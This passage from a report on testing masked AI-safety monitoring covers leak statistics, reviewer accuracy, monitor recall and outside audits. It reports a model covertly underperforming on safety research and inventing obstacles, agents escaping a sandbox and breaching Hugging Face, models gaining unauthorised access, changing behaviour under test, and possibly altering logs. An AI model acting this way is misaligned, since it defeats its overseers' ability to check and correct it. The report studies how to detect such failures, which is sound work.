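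Finding no leaks does not prove that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

With 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%, which would allow leaks from 10,000 sessions a day in a service that handles 10 million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials.

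Testing flagged sessions separately is more efficient. That service produces about 10,000 flags a day. If 3,000 trials with forced flags show no leaks, the limit of 0.1% applies to those 10,000 sessions, which allows about ten leaks a day. Unflagged sessions can leak only by other routes, such as error logs and timing, which software can check in bulk.

If a secret does leak, testers should find the cause and run many more trials like the one that failed. One leak in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the leak rate only to about 0.16%, but the fault behind it may expose every message in a particular language or file format.

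### Telling pairs of sessions apart

Planted secrets reveal only the leaks that someone thought to look for. A broader test checks whether an observer can tell two harmless sessions apart by any means. Testers write two versions of a session that differ in one detail, such as whether the patient has diabetes or asthma. They choose one at random, run it through the system and show the masked view to a guesser, who knows both versions and has to say which one was used. The guesser can be a person or a program trained on earlier trials.

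If nothing leaks, the guesser will be right about half the time. In 1,000 trials, chance alone would usually produce between 469 and 531 correct answers. A score of 520 is therefore no evidence of a leak, but 560 is strong evidence.

Randomly chosen pairs of sessions make almost any system look good, because nearly all of them will produce no alerts. Testers should choose pairs likely to produce different results, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses and a request for a recipe. Suppose the monitor flags the nurse's question 10% of the time and never flags the recipe. Someone who guesses "nurse" after an alert and "recipe" otherwise will be right 55% of the time. In other pairs, the sessions should differ in length or language, since processing time can reveal both.

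The same method can check a claim of differential privacy. Suppose a provider claims an ε of 0.1 for the counts it publishes. A guesser sees counts that include one of two sessions and guesses which one. It says "the first" 60% of the time when the first was included and 40% of the time when the second was. The ratio is 1.5, so ε must be at least ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If there are enough trials to rule out luck, the software has a fault. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a better guesser might have exposed a fault.

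### Comparing reviewers' verdicts

A system can pass the privacy tests by showing reviewers so little that they cannot do their job. To check for this, testers can prepare cases with known answers, each in a masked and a full version. They assign the versions at random, and no reviewer sees both versions of the same case. Reviewers who get the masked version should be able to request more text when the disclosure rule allows it, as they would in practice.

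Suppose the results for 400 cases are as follows.

| | Full version judged correctly | Full version judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Masked version judged correctly** | 340 | 12 |
| **Masked version judged wrongly** | 36 | 12 |

Reviewers were right about 376 of the full cases (94%) and 352 of the masked ones (88%). Only the 48 cases with different outcomes show the effect of masking. Reviewers were right only on the full version in 36 of these and only on the masked version in 12. If masking made no difference, the split should be about 24 to 24, and one as uneven as 36 to 12 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The 95% interval for the loss of accuracy is about 3 to 9 percentage points.

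Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the kind of mistake. If most of the 36 cases are authorised security tests that reviewers mistook for attacks, the provider should require reviewers to look for context that could clear the user before they act. If most are attacks that reviewers dismissed, redaction may be removing evidence such as server addresses. The test set should include many cases in which the masked text changes the answer, because a set made up mostly of ordinary cases would make masking look harmless.

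Testers should also record how often reviewers asked for more text and how much harmless content they then read. If reviewers match their full-text accuracy only by unmasking every session, masking has not protected privacy. Two reviewers should both see the full text in a separate group of cases, to show how often reviewers disagree even without masking.

### Testing again after a change

A change that looks minor can invalidate earlier results. A new version of the answering model produces different activations, so a probe trained on the old version may stop working. A new line in the policy can make the monitor flag a harmless subject. A lower threshold can send the redaction software kinds of text it has never processed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

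If recall falls from 90% to 85%, testing each version on a separate set of 200 cases will usually fail to show a clear difference. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 680 cases per version. Running the same cases through both versions is more efficient, because testers can look directly at the cases the old version caught and the new one missed.

Developers who reuse the same cases gradually adjust the system to pass them, so the provider should keep one fixed set for comparing versions and write a new set for each major release. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, 20 tests of an unchanged system have a 64% chance of showing at least one. The provider should therefore repeat any test with a surprising result before changing the monitor.

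### Misses that nobody can see

Recall is easy to measure on invented cases, but masking makes it very hard to measure on real traffic. A provider can confirm that 90 flagged sessions were dangerous, but it cannot tell whether there were 100 dangerous sessions in total or 900, because nobody is allowed to read the sessions that the monitor didn't flag.

Even companies that can read everything have missed serious cases. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that, when doing safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misalignment, and its researchers noticed it while using the model. OpenAI then tested the model on matched tasks, and it completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the work was described as safety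 research and 16% when it was not. If the model had done this only in masked customer sessions, nobody at OpenAI could have noticed.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some transcripts it should have covered. Anthropic discovered the gap while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. It then ran simple checks for signs of internet access on 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the checks selected. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

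That is reassuring, but finding four out of four known cases is consistent with a recall as low as 47%. The second search was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. A provider that deletes unflagged sessions immediately cannot search them again when it learns that its monitor had a gap.

Four methods can partly replace reading unflagged content.

| Method | What it measures well | What it can miss | Private text that people read |
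|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Recall on dangers that testers can imagine | Unfamiliar dangers | None |
| Consented samples | False positives on ordinary traffic | Rare misuse, and attackers, who are unlikely to consent | Only what users agreed to share |
| Review by the customer | Misuse that the customer discovers independently | Anything the customer overlooks or hides | The customer reads its own records |
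| Replay of known incidents | Whether a new system would catch an old failure | Failures of a different kind | The records of the incident |

Planted cases should be the main method because testers know the right answers and can make as many cases as they need. They work best for misuse by people, where an invented request can look exactly like a real one. Testing for misbehaviour by the model is harder. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. OpenAI found that some models respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so tests can overstate or understate misbehaviour.

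Consented samples are much less useful for finding misses. In the service with 10 million daily sessions, the monitor misses about ten dangerous ones a day. If users who consent are typical, someone would have to read about a million sessions to find one miss. Sampling more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold would help find misses in that range, but not those with much lower scores.

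In another use of real conversations, OpenAI removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point, which gives more realistic material than invented tasks. This method has the weaknesses of redaction, so users should know about it, and using a hospital's sessions would require the hospital's explicit agreement.

Customers can find incidents the monitor missed without showing anyone else their text. Suppose hospitals discover 20 incidents through their own investigations, and the monitor had flagged 15 of them. The estimated recall would be 75%, with a 95% interval of 53% to 89%. This estimate is probably too high if the incidents hospitals notice are the easiest for a monitor to catch. Even so, providers should ask customers to report missed incidents as well as respond to alerts, because no other method tests the monitor on real attacks it did not flag.

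### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists ways the company tests its monitors, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a system). The best-known result comes from the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the layered monitor it built after the incident. As Business Today reports, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later, so a team that responded promptly would have had more than a day to stop them.

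The replay shows that the new system can recognise this incident, and OpenAI should keep running the test. But it is weak evidence of recall, because one success in one attempt is consistent with a true rate as low as 5%. OpenAI also knew how the incident had unfolded when it expanded the system, so this was not a held-out case. A monitor that flagged everything would also have passed, and the published timings do not include how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary work.

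A replay also cannot show whether live agents would have behaved differently if a person had interrupted them or if they had known about the new monitoring. The monitor also needs unaltered records. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should protect logs and the software that displays them as security-critical systems, because an agent that can alter its own records can hide what it did. A replay cannot test whether an agent could do this, because it starts with records that survived intact.

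A replay also cannot show whether people would have acted on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI responded faster when a model in training reached the internet in September. A person was soon reviewing the alert, but Rein cites OpenAI's statement that it stopped the run 2.5 hours later.

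A provider can test the human response by sending planted cases through the live system unannounced and measuring how long it takes someone to stop the activity. In masked monitoring, the measured time should include any time reviewers spend getting access to hidden text. If a reviewer needs a manager's approval to open a message and the manager is asleep, an alert raised after 30 minutes may not lead to action until the next morning.

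### Outside checks

A provider that designs, runs and reports its own tests can choose the results that look best. If an outside auditor tests a build and records its digital fingerprint, attestation can show that customers are using the same build. The fingerprint has to cover the monitor's model, policy text and threshold as well as the program. Otherwise, the provider could lower the threshold after the test without changing the fingerprint. The auditor still has to run the other tests, because attestation doesn't show how well the software works.

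OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its systems more closely. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* (2026) reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to carry out what it calls "embedded assessments". The table draws on statements by OpenAI and the assessors, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

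| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that monitors may have missed | One training run, with a broader test of the monitors not yet agreed |
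| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's assessment addresses hidden misses most directly, because METR can sample the training run's transcripts as well as the monitoring records and look for misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

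Critics argue that the access is too limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that outside evaluators would have access like an employee's. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired found the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, notes that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds. These limits are serious, but Apollo's terms prevent OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable.

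For masked monitoring, the more important gap is that the assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of their published descriptions includes testing what OpenAI's staff can learn about customers from alerts. An outside group could test this without seeing any real customer's text. It would need an ordinary business account for its planted sessions, a copy of everything OpenAI's staff received as a result, and permission to run the tests without warning the reviewers.

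Even a careful outside reader can reach the wrong conclusion from a public report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. They thought it probably was, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had included in an internal version of the report but left out of the public one led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

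The review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

METR had better terms for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anyone who tests masked monitoring should have the same right. Some details must stay secret, but customers should know when they cannot see the evidence behind a favourable result.
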